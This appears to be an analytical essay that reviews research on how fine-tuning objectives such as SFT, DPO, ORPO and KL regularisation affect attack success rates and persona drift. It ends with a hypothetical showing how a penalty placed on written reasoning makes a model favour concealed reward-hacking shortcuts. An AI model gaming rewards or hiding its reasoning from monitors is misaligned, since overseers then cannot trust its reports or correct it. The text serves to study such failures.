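Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective has little effect on safety at small training budgets but becomes a primary influence at larger ones. They report that supervised fine-tuning and DPO make models increasingly vulnerable as training continues, while ORPO and KL regularisation limit the damage. Their plots for one of the attacks show this pattern on GSM8K, with models trained with ORPO the least vulnerable at large budgets. Results for five models from four families group mainly by model at 25,000 tokens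 but start to group by objective at 400,000.

The results are less clear when averaged over all five attacks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals for GSM8K.

| Objective | GSM8K | Range over the other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5–11.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9–12.4% |
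| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9–12.3% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8–12.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 11.2–12.4% |
| KL regularisation | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0–12.0% |

On each of the other three tasks, the intervals for all six objectives overlap. On GSM8K, ORPO did best, but its interval overlaps with supervised fine-tuning's. KL regularisation had the highest average attack success, although the paper describes it as protective.

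Averaging over budgets does not explain the KL result, although it can hide a difference that appears only late in training. If all objectives were similar at small budgets and KL regularisation was safer than supervised fine-tuning at large ones, KL regularisation should have a lower average than supervised fine-tuning, but its average is 3 points higher.

The results at the largest budget also raise doubts. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, Vennemeyer and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. If these figures cover the same attacks as the averages, the difference was only 0.6 points at this budget, compared with 3.3 points on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the difference grew with training. The model trained with ORPO also solved fewer mathematics problems at this budget, 60.0% compared with 73.5% for inoculation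 prompting.

The KL regularisation coefficient was only 0.001, so it is hard to see why this method should differ much from supervised fine-tuning. Individual training runs may have varied by more than the confidence intervals indicate, which could explain the difference. The formula in the paper subtracts the divergence from the loss, which would reward moving away from the original model, but this may be a misprint.

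The clearest differences between training objectives were in persona drift. The models answered questions designed to reveal narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and drift was measured by how often their answers matched those traits. At training budgets of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning increased these matches the most, and inoculation prompting had a similar effect. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no statistically significant change at any budget. Results on most other behavioural tests, including truthfulness and toxicity, changed little under any objective, so the drift was not a general decline in safety.

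Even these differences don't isolate the effect of the loss's shape, because the training data also differed. DPO and ORPO used pairs that included unsafe responses as the ones to reject, while supervised fine-tuning used no such examples. If ORPO makes a model safer, the reason could be that its training data included these rejected responses.

DPO and ORPO make a better comparison, since both learned from pairs in which the rejected response was unsafe. ORPO's average attack success on GSM8K was 2.3 points lower than DPO's, but their intervals meet at 7.8%, and neither was consistently better on the other tasks. The main difference between them is ORPO's supervised term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. In the example with three possible responses, that term would favour the outcome that gives the preferred response a probability of 79.5% over the one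 that gives it 1.5%. Vennemeyer and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

In an older comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same responses and preferences with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO, which differed only in how they used the strength of each preference. On Arena Hard, a test of helpfulness with difficult user requests, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. Training the same language model by reinforcement learning with their best reward model gave 58.6 with one algorithm and 85.0 with another. The algorithm made a much larger difference than the version of the DPO loss, but these results measure helpfulness, not safety.

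### A penalty in the wrong place

Changing what training rewards can alter a model's behaviour whatever the shape of the loss. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to discourage a language model from taking shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning. "Shortcut" here means a way to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, not a feature that happens to correlate with the label.

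If a successful shortcut earns a reward of 1, and a penalty subtracts 0.5 when the written reasoning mentions the shortcut, then an open shortcut earns 0.5 and a concealed one earns 1. Any training method that increases the average reward will favour concealment, whatever loss it uses.

Without the misplaced penalty, open and concealed shortcuts would earn the same reward. Implicit bias could then decide which became more common, through the model's earlier habits and the details of training. The penalty makes concealment more rewarding, so implicit bias no longer decides between them.
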